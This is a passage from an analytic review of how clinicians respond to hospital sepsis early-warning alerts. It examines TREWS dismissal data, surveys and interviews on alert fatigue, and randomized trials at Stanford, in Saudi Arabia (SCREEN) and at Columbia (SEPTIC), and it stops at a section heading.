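| Kaiser, Advance Alert Monitor | Remote nurses | 1 a day per 35 patients | Deaths within 30 days | 16% lower risk | 31 months | One figure only |

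The rates differ partly because the hospitals measured responses differently. UC San Diego's 94% includes every alert a nurse answered, even if the answer was that there was no infection. The 55% who promised to call a doctor is a fairer comparison with Duke's 14%, though the gap is still wide. Ochsner's figures include only responses with an action in the record, which is a stricter test than either.

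Alert volume and accuracy probably account for much of the rest, but comparing these sites can't establish which matters more. Duke's NEWS alert fired about four times per patient and was right 2.2% of the time at the academic hospital. At Kaiser, only 8% of ward stays reached the alert threshold, and patients who reached it had a model-estimated risk of deterioration of at least 8%. Staff would be expected to respond better at Kaiser whether the problem is overload from too many alerts or discounting of inaccurate ones. To separate the two effects, a hospital would have to reduce the number of alerts without raising their PPV, for example by running the same alert for a random half of its ward patients, and few hospitals would agree to that.

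The recipient's other duties may also matter. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, most students who were given an extra task ignored unreliable alarms. A ward nurse who gets an alert while caring for several patients is in a similar position. Kaiser's rapid response nurses, whose job is to answer such calls, are more like the students who had time to check. Duke adopted a similar arrangement after ten years, switching from ward nurses to charge nurses and then to a dedicated response team.

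The teams that reported good results at UC San Diego, Ochsner and Kaiser had also built or adapted the systems they were evaluating, whereas the Duke team that reported poor response was evaluating a score designed elsewhere. On-site developers can fix an alert quickly and train staff to use it, which may actually improve response, but they also have more reason to publish when response is good.

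When alerts go to a few dedicated nurses, each nurse receives more of them. If Duke's 8.7 pages a day go to one charge nurse per 12-hour shift, a nurse who works three shifts a week would receive about 55 a month, more than 30 times as many as a nurse at UC San Diego. These nurses should become desensitized sooner than ward staff. Duke Raleigh's comparison of pages with notes could detect desensitization if the hospital tracks each nurse separately for a year or more.

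## Which alerts clinicians dismiss, and the reasons they give

A response rate doesn't show whether staff respond to the right alerts. If doctors dismiss 60% of alerts, they could be missing most of the sepsis cases or almost none. Researchers at Johns Hopkins compared clinicians' judgments of more than 28,000 flagged patients with a later classification of those patients. The clinicians mostly dismissed false alerts, but they also dismissed more sepsis cases than the model missed. Clinicians there and elsewhere have explained in interviews and surveys why they dismiss alerts, and alert logs support some of their reasons.

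### Sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins

The Johns Hopkins model is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) analyzed its alerts at five hospitals in Maryland and the Washington area from April 2018 to March 2020. Before each launch, the team chose a threshold that gave 80% sensitivity on that hospital's past records.

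TREWS shows an alert as an icon in the patient list, without interrupting anyone. A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant can click the icon to see the measurements behind the alert and record whether they think the patient has sepsis at that moment. A nurse can look at the alert first and pass it on, but nobody has to respond. At one of the five hospitals, the site of *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians' feedback led the developers to delay each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction.

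The model screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the flagged patients, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. These figures come from a preprint. *Human–machine teaming* quotes matching figures from the 2022 journal version, *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*.

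Only a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis, so probability matching would have produced a response rate nearer 25% than 89%. The alerts were also rare. The 1,965 clinicians who used the tool evaluated an average of 14 patients each over 11 to 24 months, depending on the hospital, so like the nurses at UC San Diego, they had little opportunity to become desensitized. The published totals cover the whole period, so they don't show whether the response rate changed from month to month. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers are entitled to revenue under a license agreement with Bayesian Health, which one of the two founded.

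### What clinicians' judgement added

Henry and colleagues later classified each patient with an automated rule that checks whether suspected infection and organ dysfunction occurred within 48 hours of each other. Subtracting the published counts from one another gives the outcome for each group of flagged patients.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged patients | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 | 25% |
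| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 | 51% |
| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 | 13% |
| Never evaluated | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 | 13% |

About seven in eight of the clinicians' dismissals were correct by the researchers' rule. Of the patients the model flagged, 25% had sepsis, compared with 51% of those the clinicians confirmed. If they had confirmed the same number of evaluated patients at random, about 2,900 would have had sepsis instead of 5,388. Most of the alerts that nobody evaluated were also false, which suggests that clinicians passed over patients who looked well rather than missing icons at random.

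But the filter also removed many true cases. The next table follows the 9,805 patients with sepsis through each step.

| Step | Patients with sepsis | Share of all sepsis cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 8,033 | 82% |
| Evaluated at any time | 7,603 | 78% |
| Confirmed at any time | 5,388 | 55% |
| Confirmed within three hours | 4,311 | 44% |
| Confirmed within one hour | 3,162 | 32% |

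The model missed 1,772 sepsis cases, and clinicians dismissed its alerts for another 2,215. System sensitivity is therefore 78% if an evaluation counts as a response and 55% if only a confirmation does. A hospital that reported only the 89% evaluation rate would not show that nearly half the sepsis cases went unconfirmed.

About 13% of patients whose alerts clinicians dismissed had sepsis, compared with 2.1% of everyone the model screened. The rate was similar, at 14.5%, among patients flagged by version 2 of Epic's model at Tufts, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. A hospital could reasonably ask someone to look at patients again a few hours after a dismissal.

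About half of the patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed did not have sepsis by the researchers' rule, so some clinicians may have deferred to the software. Several interviewees in *Human–machine teaming* worried that colleagues would follow a tool instead of making their own assessments. One possible harm is unnecessary antibiotics, but Henry and colleagues did not measure overprescribing.

The classification is uncertain, which affects both tables. It covers the whole hospital stay, while the clinician judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. If a doctor correctly dismissed an alert on Monday and the patient developed sepsis on Thursday, that alert would still count as a dismissed sepsis case. The rule also relies partly on orders that indicate suspected infection. A doctor who confirms an alert is more likely to place those orders, which makes confirmations look more accurate.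 A doctor who wrongly dismisses one may never place them, so the patient could be classified as not having had sepsis.

### Unconfirmed patients who received treatment

The 45% of sepsis patients whose sepsis no clinician confirmed in TREWS may still have been treated. Clinicians could respond to an alert, or recognize sepsis without one, and order antibiotics without entering their assessment in the tool.

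Doctors often dismissed alerts for sepsis patients who started antibiotics soon afterward. The researchers identified sepsis patients who had no antibiotic order before the alert, received antibiotics within 24 hours after it, and continued them for at least four days or until death or transfer. Doctors had dismissed the alert within three hours for 712 of these patients, so at least 32% of the 2,215 dismissed sepsis cases received a full course of antibiotics that began within a day of the alert. Some doctors presumably changed their minds as new results arrived, and others may have been treating an infection they did not consider to be sepsis.

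After adjustment for differences between patients, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. According to Physician's Weekly, a companion study of 6,877 patients with sepsis found that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians did so within that time.

These differences probably overstate the harm done by dismissing an alert. A patient with obvious sepsis would get both a quick confirmation and quick antibiotics, even if confirming the alert changed nothing. Doctors also dismissed more alerts for severely ill patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Both studies adjusted for differences between patients, but they could not adjust for what doctors saw at the bedside and the record left out.

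### Recent alerts and recent use

Henry and colleagues also examined which alerts clinicians evaluated within three hours. They studied 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within a day of it. Clinicians evaluated 80% of these alerts within three hours.

They were 6% less likely to do so when the unit had received an unusually high number of alerts in the previous 24 hours (more than two and more than the unit's median). The rate was around 80%, so this is a drop of about five percentage points. The number of recent admissions made no measurable difference, so the drop may have more to do with the alerts than with how busy the unit was. This fits alert overload, although the effect is small compared with those in the reminder studies by Ancker and colleagues and by Murad and colleagues.

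Clinicians who had evaluated a true alert were no more likely to dismiss it when there had been many recent alerts (risk ratio 1.01, where 1 means no difference). If a run of false alerts had taught them to discount the next one, dismissals should have risen. But one day is a short time to learn that, and clinicians may have formed their opinion of the alert long before.

Clinicians who had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one on time. If exposure simply desensitized clinicians, this group would have been less likely to do so, because their exposure was the most recent. Henry and colleagues suggest that familiarity made the tool seem easier to use or more accurate, or that some clinicians are more willing to use new tools.

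If the second explanation is right, the result is weak evidence about desensitization. Suppose half the clinicians always answer 90% of their alerts, the other half always answer 50%, and everyone gets one alert a month. Of the clinicians who answered last month's alert, 76% will answer this month's, compared with 57% of those who didn't. The first group is a third more likely to respond, although nobody's behavior has changed. The study also measured recent experience by the number of alerts a clinician had evaluated, so someone who had ignored ten alerts in a month would count as having none. A test of desensitization would have to track how each clinician's response changed as the total number of alerts they had received increased.

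### Which true alerts doctors dismissed

Henry and colleagues studied mistaken dismissals by comparing the 712 patients whose alerts clinicians had dismissed with 1,751 similar patients whose alerts clinicians had confirmed. The table shows how much each factor changed the chance of a dismissal, after adjustment for the others.

| Patient or shift | Chance of dismissal | 95% confidence interval |
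|---|---|---|
| More severe acute illness | 46% higher | 28% to 66% higher |
| At most one key sign of sepsis | 28% higher | 6% to 45% higher |
| Alert between 3 PM and 11 PM | 20% higher | 9% to 33% higher |
| Alert between 11 PM and 7 AM | 19% higher | 7% to 36% higher |
| Alert between 7 AM and 3 PM | 12% higher | 1% lower to 28% higher |
| Chronic illness that makes fluids risky | 8% higher | 3% lower to 22% higher |
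| Over 70 years old | 31% lower | 25% to 40% lower |

The key signs were a raised lactate level, an abnormal white blood cell count and an abnormal temperature. It makes sense for doctors to doubt an alert when most of these are missing, but those are also the cases in which software could add the most to their judgement. The evidence that doctors dismissed such alerts more often is weaker than the table suggests, because without statistical adjustment they dismissed alerts about equally often whether or not the signs were present.

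Severe illness had the largest effect on whether clinicians dismissed an alert. The researchers attribute this to very sick patients often having other conditions that could explain the same abnormal measurements. Their test of this idea was inconclusive. Dismissal was 11% more likely when the patient had a heart attack, stroke or acute respiratory failure during the stay, but the margin of error included no effect.

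Doctors may dismiss fewer alerts for older patients because they know that older patients deteriorate more easily. This would be reasonable, but it would still lead to more mistaken dismissals among younger patients. Because the analysis included only patients with sepsis, it can't show how many false alerts doctors correctly dismissed by the same reasoning.

The adjusted shift figures need caution because they appear to compare each shift with a baseline that doesn't exist. Every alert falls into one of the three shifts, so the chance of dismissal can't be higher in each shift than in the other two. Comparing the shifts with each other is more informative, and the difference between evening and daytime is only about 7%. In the unadjusted data, doctors were 13% less likely to dismiss a true alert during the day and 15% more likely to do so overnight. Doctors probably dismiss more true alerts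 later in the day, but the difference is modest.

Where clinicians worked mattered more than most of these factors. Emergency clinicians were 61% less likely than ward clinicians to dismiss a true alert before adjustment, and were still less likely to do so after adjustment. Emergency clinicians know little about a new patient and follow a set protocol for sepsis, while a ward team may already have another explanation for a patient's condition. Emergency clinicians also open records more often, which could explain why they were 22% more likely to evaluate an alert on time.

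### False alerts and patients already receiving treatment

Clinicians who find sepsis alerts unhelpful most often say that the patient doesn't have sepsis or that the team is already treating it. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026) surveyed doctors in training at Penn State's main hospital in March 2022. The hospital's rule-based alert popped up whenever a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria. Of the 80 trainees who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. The researchers asked 67 trainees who found fault with the alert or its companion treatment tool to choose their reasons from a list.

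| Reason | Trainees who chose it |
|---|---|
| The alert appeared for patients without sepsis | 75% |
| The patient was already receiving treatment for sepsis | 69% |
| The alerts were too frequent | 67% |
| The alert interrupted at the wrong moment | 51% |

The trainees could choose several reasons, so the table doesn't show which mattered most. Only 92 of the 673 trainees the researchers contacted took part, and people annoyed by the alert may have been more eager to answer.

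Hospital records support the two leading reasons clinicians give for dismissing alerts. Most sepsis alerts are false, and patients were already receiving treatment in more than three-quarters of both the flagged sepsis cases at Michigan and the positive screenings at Ochsner. In *Tempo*, Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) mention another deployed sepsis model whose alerts largely duplicated clinicians' own judgement. Its developers then redesigned it to predict further ahead.

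Part of the problem at Penn State was the alert screen, which had no button for "already being treated," an option a third of the critics asked for. Doctors could silence the alert for a while by recording why treatment wasn't needed, but the screen didn't show this option, and 36 of the 80 trainees didn't know about it. A doctor who only closed the window would see the alert again, and the log would record repeated overrides of a true alert for a patient who was receiving the right care.

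Staff may also respond to alerts they don't trust because the hospital requires it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American magazine for its article *AI enters the exam room* that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. The article reports that hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one. If Mitchell's personal estimate is right, these alerts are much more accurate than most sepsis alerts, yet colleagues still have trouble trusting them. This distrust would not appear in a log of evaluations, because the response rate would stay high as long as staff followed the policy.

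### Alerts that doctors can't verify

*Human–machine teaming* offers one explanation for why doctors reject alerts when the usual signs are missing. Between October 2018 and April 2019, researchers interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who used TREWS at the community hospital. The clinicians came to trust the system by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and talking to the developers, and they did not need to understand how the model worked. But they wanted to confirm each alert by examining the patient, and they relied on their own judgement when it conflicted with the alert.

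The interviewers asked clinicians what would persuade them to act on an alert before symptoms appeared. Some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others wanted to see cases in which someone had dismissed an alert and the patient later turned out to have sepsis. The TREWS counts include many such cases, but an individual doctor might never hear of one, especially if the patient had since moved to another ward. Hospitals could send doctors these outcomes, which would also correct some of the excessive distrust that comes from remembering only the false alerts.

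These interviews fit the finding that doctors dismissed more true alerts when key signs were absent, a finding based partly on data from the same hospital. The agreement is limited because that finding depended on the statistical adjustment. The interviewers also spoke only to volunteers who had used TREWS for at least six months, and clinicians who had given up on the tool would have been less likely to take part.

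All 20 clinicians preferred TREWS to the rule-based pop-up it replaced. One physician recalled that the old alert prompted them to order another lactate test every time someone opened the chart, even after a doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. The clinicians may like TREWS partly because the earlier alert was so bad. If so, clinicians at a hospital installing its first sepsis alert might be less receptive.

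### Clicking from habit

Some clinicians admit to dismissing alerts without thinking. Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (*Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, 2022) interviewed six nurses and nine doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at the University of Pennsylvania in 2020 and 2021. One of them described repeatedly choosing "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen and get on with another task. The log would record that click as a clinical judgement, which would mislead a researcher using the log to study how well clinicians recognize sepsis.

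The same person had a reasonable excuse, because they had followed the patient for days and were confident in the treatment plan. A nurse in the study recalled an earlier sepsis alert at the hospital and believed that managers had withdrawn it because it went off too often and wasn't always accurate. The nurse's account is unconfirmed, but Michigan similarly paused its alerts when nurses complained.

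*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, published in February 2026, gives the fullest description of how dismissing alerts becomes a habit. It is based on interviews with 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals about rule-based alerts, mostly for drugs and routine care. The doctors said they had read each kind of alert the first time, then learned to recognize it by its title or layout and dismiss it on sight. Many felt worn out by alerts that took effort to interpret, rather than by the ones they dismissed this way, and that effort eventually led some doctors to click automatically as well.

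This account is consistent with how quickly prescribers at Duke closed most inpatient pop-ups. But timing alone can't identify alert fatigue, because some of the Australian doctors found an alert useful even when they closed it quickly. A glance was enough to remind them of something. A slow response is also ambiguous, since it could mean careful thought or a confusing screen.

Several doctors said that making a mistake, or moving to a new role, had broken the habit for a while. One said that complacency returned after a long time without another error. This is the clearest first-hand description of desensitization in these interviews, and researchers could test it. If this pattern is common, a doctor's response rate should jump after a missed case and then gradually fall, even if the alert's volume and PPV stay the same. Changing the alert's appearance might not help for long. One participant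 said that people stop noticing an alert that appears 20 times a day, whatever color it is.

The doctors complained about irrelevant alerts, repeats and several alerts arriving at once, but seldom about the total number. Ancker and colleagues similarly found that acceptance fell with repeats and with the number of reminders per visit. The doctors also reported more fatigue on after-hours shifts, when they covered several wards under time pressure, and at the start of a shift, when they didn't yet know the patients. The after-hours complaint is consistent with the direction of the TREWS shift data. The start-of-shift complaint would be easy to check by comparing dismissals in the first and last hours of a shift, but Henry and colleagues grouped alerts into eight-hour blocks.

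Other reasons don't appear in alert logs. New doctors watched colleagues click through alerts and copied them. When an alert went to the whole team, each person could assume that someone else would deal with it. Either of these could make a ward's response rate low from the first day, with no decline for researchers to measure.

### Junior and senior staff

Less experienced clinicians seem to benefit more from sepsis alerts, though the evidence comes from small surveys. In *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm*, Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues (2024) surveyed emergency staff at UC San Diego about COMPOSER between May and September 2023. They messaged nearly 250 people caring for a patient with an alert and received 114 responses, including 76 from physicians and 34 from nurses. The questions concerned a specific patient, so the answers depended less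 on general impressions than those in the Penn State survey.

Overall, 38% of respondents found the alert useful, 23% did not and 39% were neutral. Staff with up to five years' experience rated it more useful than more experienced staff did. Of the less experienced physicians, 14% said the alert had changed how they managed the patient, but none of the more experienced physicians did. The survey included only 76 physicians, so the 14% is ten people at most.

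Ramesh and colleagues also conclude that nurses saw more benefit than physicians, but their results don't support this. Both before and after the alert, nurses were more likely than physicians to think that the patient had sepsis. The two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the alert or in how much it changed their expectations. They also received it differently, as a pop-up for nurses and a mark on the department's patient board for physicians. An earlier survey at the University of Pennsylvania (Ginestra et al., 2019) did find that nurses and physicians differed significantly in their acceptance of a machine-learning sepsis alert for inpatients.

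Few physicians changed their management, although nurses at the same hospital had promised to notify a doctor after about 55% of alerts. If both findings are typical, physicians already knew the information in most of those notifications or did not find it convincing. Counting notifications would then greatly overstate how often the alert affected treatment.

In the Australian interviews, many junior doctors assumed that their seniors suffered more from alert fatigue, but the more senior participants said they had found alerts more tiring when they were new, because they weren't sure how to respond. An alert can be both more useful and more tiring for a beginner, who has more to learn from it and needs longer to interpret it. Henry and colleagues had no data on how long each clinician had been in practice, so the question can't be settled from the TREWS logs.

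### Nurses who say they would override an alert

Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026), in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. The hospital was gradually introducing software that scored patients' risk of deterioration and reordered nurses' task lists. The nurses rated how likely they would be to override the software in each of eight situations. The possible total scores ranged from 8 to 40.

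Nurses who reported the most alert fatigue were more inclined to override alerts, with an average score of 18.9 compared with 9.4 among those who reported the least. Fatigue remained the strongest predictor after adjustment for other factors. Nurses were also more inclined to override alerts if they felt distressed by conflicts between their ethical judgement and their working conditions, or if they felt less safe speaking up in their team.

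Part of the link between fatigue and the intention to override alerts came from the wording of the questionnaire. One statement used to measure fatigue, "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them," itself describes overriding, so a nurse who agreed with it would naturally score higher on the intention to override. Even the most fatigued group averaged 2.4 out of 5 per situation on that intention, below the midpoint, so these nurses were not planning to reject most alerts.

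The survey measured what nurses said they would do, and the researchers had no logs to compare with the answers. Only 47 of the nurses had received formal training on any of the tools, so many may have been expressing a general attitude to AI. Some of the intended overrides would also have been correct. In one situation, the software labels a stable patient as high-risk and the nurse continues with the existing plan, which could be right if the nurse has just examined the patient.

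### A refusal at the bedside

An override can be hard to judge from a log, as one nurse's experience shows. Scientific American describes an elderly woman who arrived by ambulance at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, with dangerously low blood pressure. A sepsis alert appeared, and the charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys could not clear a large volume of fluid, which might have ended up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

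This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. If it is accurate, Hart was right to refuse even if the woman had sepsis, because Hart objected to the treatment, not the diagnosis. A study would misclassify this case if it counted every override of a true alert as a mistake, or if it counted any treatment as agreement with the alert.

Concern about fluids does not seem to explain many of the dismissals at Johns Hopkins. Henry and colleagues tested this because confirming a TREWS alert can commit a doctor to a protocol that includes large volumes of fluid. Patients with chronic kidney disease, heart failure or chronic lung disease were only 8% more likely to have a true alert dismissed, and the difference could have been due to chance.

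To find out how many overrides resemble Hart's, researchers would have to read the notes and ask the staff involved soon afterwards. Reviewers did part of this in the primary care study of drug-interaction alerts and judged most overrides appropriate. For TREWS, Henry and colleagues relied on an automated rule and the length of the antibiotic course. These measures show which patients with dismissed alerts probably had sepsis, but not whether the doctor had a good reason to dismiss the alert at the time.

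## Trials of sepsis alerts and what they show about response

Alert logs record what staff did after an alert, but not whether it helped patients. A randomized trial can measure this by showing alerts for some patients and hiding them for others, although its result reflects the combined effect of the model, the response and the treatment. In a trial at Stanford, a fairly accurate alert changed little, probably because doctors were already treating most of the patients. In a much larger trial in Saudi Arabia, mortality was lower with alerts, but only after statistical adjustment. The trials provide little evidence about whether clinicians respond less over time, because they mostly report one average for the whole study.

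### How a low response hides an effect

Suppose acting on an alert lowers a patient's risk of getting antibiotics late by 5 percentage points, and staff act on 40% of alerts. The average reduction among all patients with an alert is then 2 points (40% of 5), because the other 60% gain nothing. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so this trial needs about six times as many patients ((5/2)² = 6.25) as one in which staff act on every alert. The table is for trials with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, in which half the patients would get antibiotics late without an alert.

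| Alerts acted on | Average effect | Patients needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 70% | 3.5 points | 3,200 |
| 40% | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 14% | 0.7 points | 80,000 |

The last row uses the share of early warning alerts that Duke's nurses did not ignore. At that rate, almost any trial a hospital could afford would fail to detect the benefit of a useful alert.

The average also doesn't show changes over time. A trial in which response fell steadily from 70% to 10% would have the same overall effect, 2 points, as one in which response stayed at 40%.

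A trial that finds no effect may therefore have tested a poor model, an alert that staff ignored, or a treatment that did not help. Researchers can tell which only if they also measure how staff respond. *An Electronic Tool for the Evaluation and Treatment of Sepsis* (2015) reports a trial of 407 intensive care patients, all covered by sepsis alerts. Some were randomly assigned to have an extra tool that helped doctors assess and treat sepsis. The tool made no difference, and the researchers suggest this was because doctors used it to place orders in only 28% of the cases where they could have. At that level of use, a trial needs about 13 times as many patients as it would if doctors always used the tool.

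*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a trial that enrolled only patients whose sepsis alert a clinician had already accepted. In alternate weeks, the software paged staff when a patient was at risk of missing treatment due within three hours. The pages increased orders and delivery of the recommended care. The trial was too small to show whether this saved lives. Many patients had negative cultures and soon stopped antibiotics, so some of the extra treatment probably went to people who didn't need it.

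### A late alert at Stanford

Stanford's trial, which began in late 2014, randomized individual patients on medical and surgical wards. The alert fired when a patient had signs of infection, organ dysfunction and at least three signs of systemic inflammation. It sent a text page to a crisis nurse, who helped deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital, and also to the patient's doctors if the patient was on a medical team. Recipients were instructed to go to the bedside and decide together whether the patient had severe sepsis. For the control group, the software recorded the alert but sent no page.

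| | Alert sent (595 patients) | Alert hidden (528 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Already on broad-spectrum antibiotics | About 66% | About 66% |
| New antibiotic order within three hours | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Transfer to intensive care within 48 hours | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Death in hospital within 30 days | 6.2% | 6.8% |

None of the differences in care or outcomes was statistically significant. The researchers had planned for 3,000 patients, but the hospital's quality committee ended the randomization early so that every eligible patient could have the alert. They had expected the alert to raise antibiotic orders by 10 percentage points among patients who truly had sepsis and only 40% of alerts to be correct, which meant a rise of 4 points overall. The margin of error around the result runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 4. The trial was therefore large enough to show that the expected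 benefit was unlikely, but not to rule out a smaller one.

Reviewers judged 61% of the alerts true, a far higher PPV than Epic's models have achieved, so a poor model is not a convincing explanation. The researchers did not report how often staff went to the bedside, but they surveyed doctors about some of the alerts. Among 26 doctors whose patients did have severe sepsis, 58% said the alert had not captured a real change in the patient's condition. Often they had already diagnosed sepsis and started treatment. Only two of the 26 gave the recommended volume of fluids. The others mainly feared overloading the patient or thought the blood pressure was not low enough. These doctors either had nothing to add or disagreed with the recommended treatment, rather than ignoring the alert out of fatigue.

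Randomizing individual patients also changes staff workload. Stanford's crisis nurses received pages for only about half the patients who met the criteria, so pages would have roughly doubled when the hospital extended the alert to everyone. If overload lowers response, such a trial will overestimate how well staff respond after a full launch. The same nurses also cared for both groups, and the alerts may have made them quicker to notice sepsis in control patients.

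### SCREEN in Saudi Arabia

SCREEN avoided both problems by randomizing whole wards. The trial included 60,055 admissions at five hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021 (Critical Care Reviews, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). Its alert was triggered when a patient scored two points within 12 hours on qSOFA, which gives one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state. This rule is simpler than NEWS and far simpler than a machine-learning model.

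SCREEN had a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward starts with the alert hidden and the wards switch it on in random order. It randomized 45 wards, and a new group of five switched on the alert every two or three months. By the end, the first five wards had used the alert for about 20 months and the last five for about two.

Staff had little chance to overlook the alert. The bedside nurse had to record that a doctor had been told, and the doctor had to record whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. The charge nurse got an audible notification on a mobile device. A dashboard showed managers what share of alerts staff on each ward had answered and how quickly. Managers also received reports every two weeks and met frequently to discuss how to improve. Each ward had training at the start of its period.

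The table covers only patients who met the alert's criteria.

| | Alert shown (4,299 patients) | Alert hidden (5,394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse acknowledged an alert | 73% | 12% |
| Doctor acknowledged an alert | 72% | 13% |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14% | 10% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14% | 7% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60% | 50% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 81% | 72% |

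Clinicians acknowledged alerts for some control patients because these patients had moved to a ward where the alert was live, or were in hospital when their own ward switched to it. This mixing would make the alert look less effective than it was.

Acknowledgment increased by about 60 percentage points, but the rate of each test or treatment rose by only 4 to 10. Most acknowledgments therefore led to no additional care. The 73% is also an average across wards that had switched at very different times. Comparing the second and eighteenth months within each of the wards that switched first would show directly whether response had faded.

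### Whether the alert explains the lower mortality

In SCREEN, 3.2% of patients admitted to wards with the alert died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those admitted to wards without it. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), or one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

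The adjustment matters so much because wards used the alert mostly in the later months, when patients were sicker. On wards with the alert, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% on wards without it, and more had weakened immune systems. The adjusted result implies that about 3.7% of the patients on wards with the alert would have died without it, which may well be right but was not observed. Critical Care Reviews warns that the result depends on how well the statistical model separated the alert's effect from everything else that changed during the pandemic.

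The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Only about 15% of patients on the alert wards triggered an alert. If only they benefited, one death prevented per 206 admissions means about 3.3 deaths prevented per 100 patients with an alert. Hospital records from before the trial showed that about 8 in 100 such patients died, so the alert would have had to prevent around 40% of their deaths. Yet only about 9 more patients in every 100 received new antibiotics, and 10 more had cultures. Unless the alert also brought treatment forward or led nurses to watch patients more closely, the extra treatment would have had to save one life for every three patients who received it, which few treatments for suspected sepsis could do.

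The secondary results are also hard to reconcile. Patients on wards with the alert were less likely to need drugs to support their blood pressure, which is consistent with a real benefit. But the odds were 24% higher for an emergency cardiac arrest call, 20% higher for starting dialysis and 30% higher for *Clostridioides difficile* infection. Extra antibiotic use could explain the additional infections. The rise in arrest calls is more puzzling, because staff who recognize deterioration earlier should prevent some arrests. They may also have become quicker to call for help. These estimates rely on adjustments similar to those used for the mortality result, so statistical doubts about the benefit apply to the harms too.

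Training and monitoring are the most likely explanation for the high acknowledgment rate. A nurse who knows a manager will see every unanswered alert has a strong reason to answer. Training might also explain part of the mortality result, since staff who learn to recognize sepsis can help patients who never trigger an alert. In that case, each alert could have had a smaller effect than the calculation above requires. However, all five hospitals ran a general sepsis awareness campaign from the start, and it reached the control wards too.

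Other trials suggest that training isn't enough by itself. Stanford also taught staff to recognize and treat sepsis and gave them a standard procedure to follow after each alert. *Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which nurses received short sepsis lessons through disruptive alerts in the patient record. Their patients' care did not improve, which the researchers blamed on delivering the lessons through alerts.

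SCREEN differed from Stanford's trial in its constant monitoring, but also in its alert rule, patients and size. The simple rule might have helped staff trust the alert, because a nurse can check all three signs at the bedside in a minute or two. Every ward started the alert and the monitoring together, so their effects can't be separated. A future trial could separate them by giving every ward the alert but sending reports to managers on only half the wards.

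### SEPTIC's four groups

Columbia University's two SEPTIC trials, at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospitals, should show more clearly what alerts do and who ought to receive them. *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* enrolled 25,668 patients, and *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients (SEPTIC-IP)* enrolled 12,284. Each patient met a rule that many hospitals use, based on signs of systemic inflammation. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to no alert, a pop-up for the nurse, a pop-up for the doctor or other prescriber, or both pop-ups. Each pop-up appeared when its recipient opened the patient's chart.

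The trials exclude patients whose sepsis treatment has already begun, which avoids the main problem at Stanford. The primary outcome is whether the patient receives a lactate test, two blood cultures and a new intravenous antimicrobial within three hours of the first alert. In the emergency trial, researchers can compare about 12,800 patients whose nurse had an alert with 12,800 whose nurse did not, if the two kinds of alert work independently. That is enough to detect a difference of 2 points, by the calculation at the start of this section. If researchers find no difference, the alert probably has little effect on whether patients get all three within three hours, at least as these hospitals used it.

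It may not be possible to explain such a result from the trials. Columbia University lists treatment times, deaths, infections and other outcomes for the inpatient trial, but no measure of whether staff read or answered the alerts. The hospitals' software probably logged staff's clicks on the alerts, so the researchers could still add such a measure.

Like Stanford, SEPTIC tests a reduced number of alerts. According to the registry entry on Syfrah (2023), emergency patients enrolled over about five months from November 2023, or roughly 160 patients a day, with a nurse alert for about 80 of them. The emergency trial finished in July 2024, but neither trial appears to have published results as of December 2026.

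### English hospitals and other comparisons without randomization

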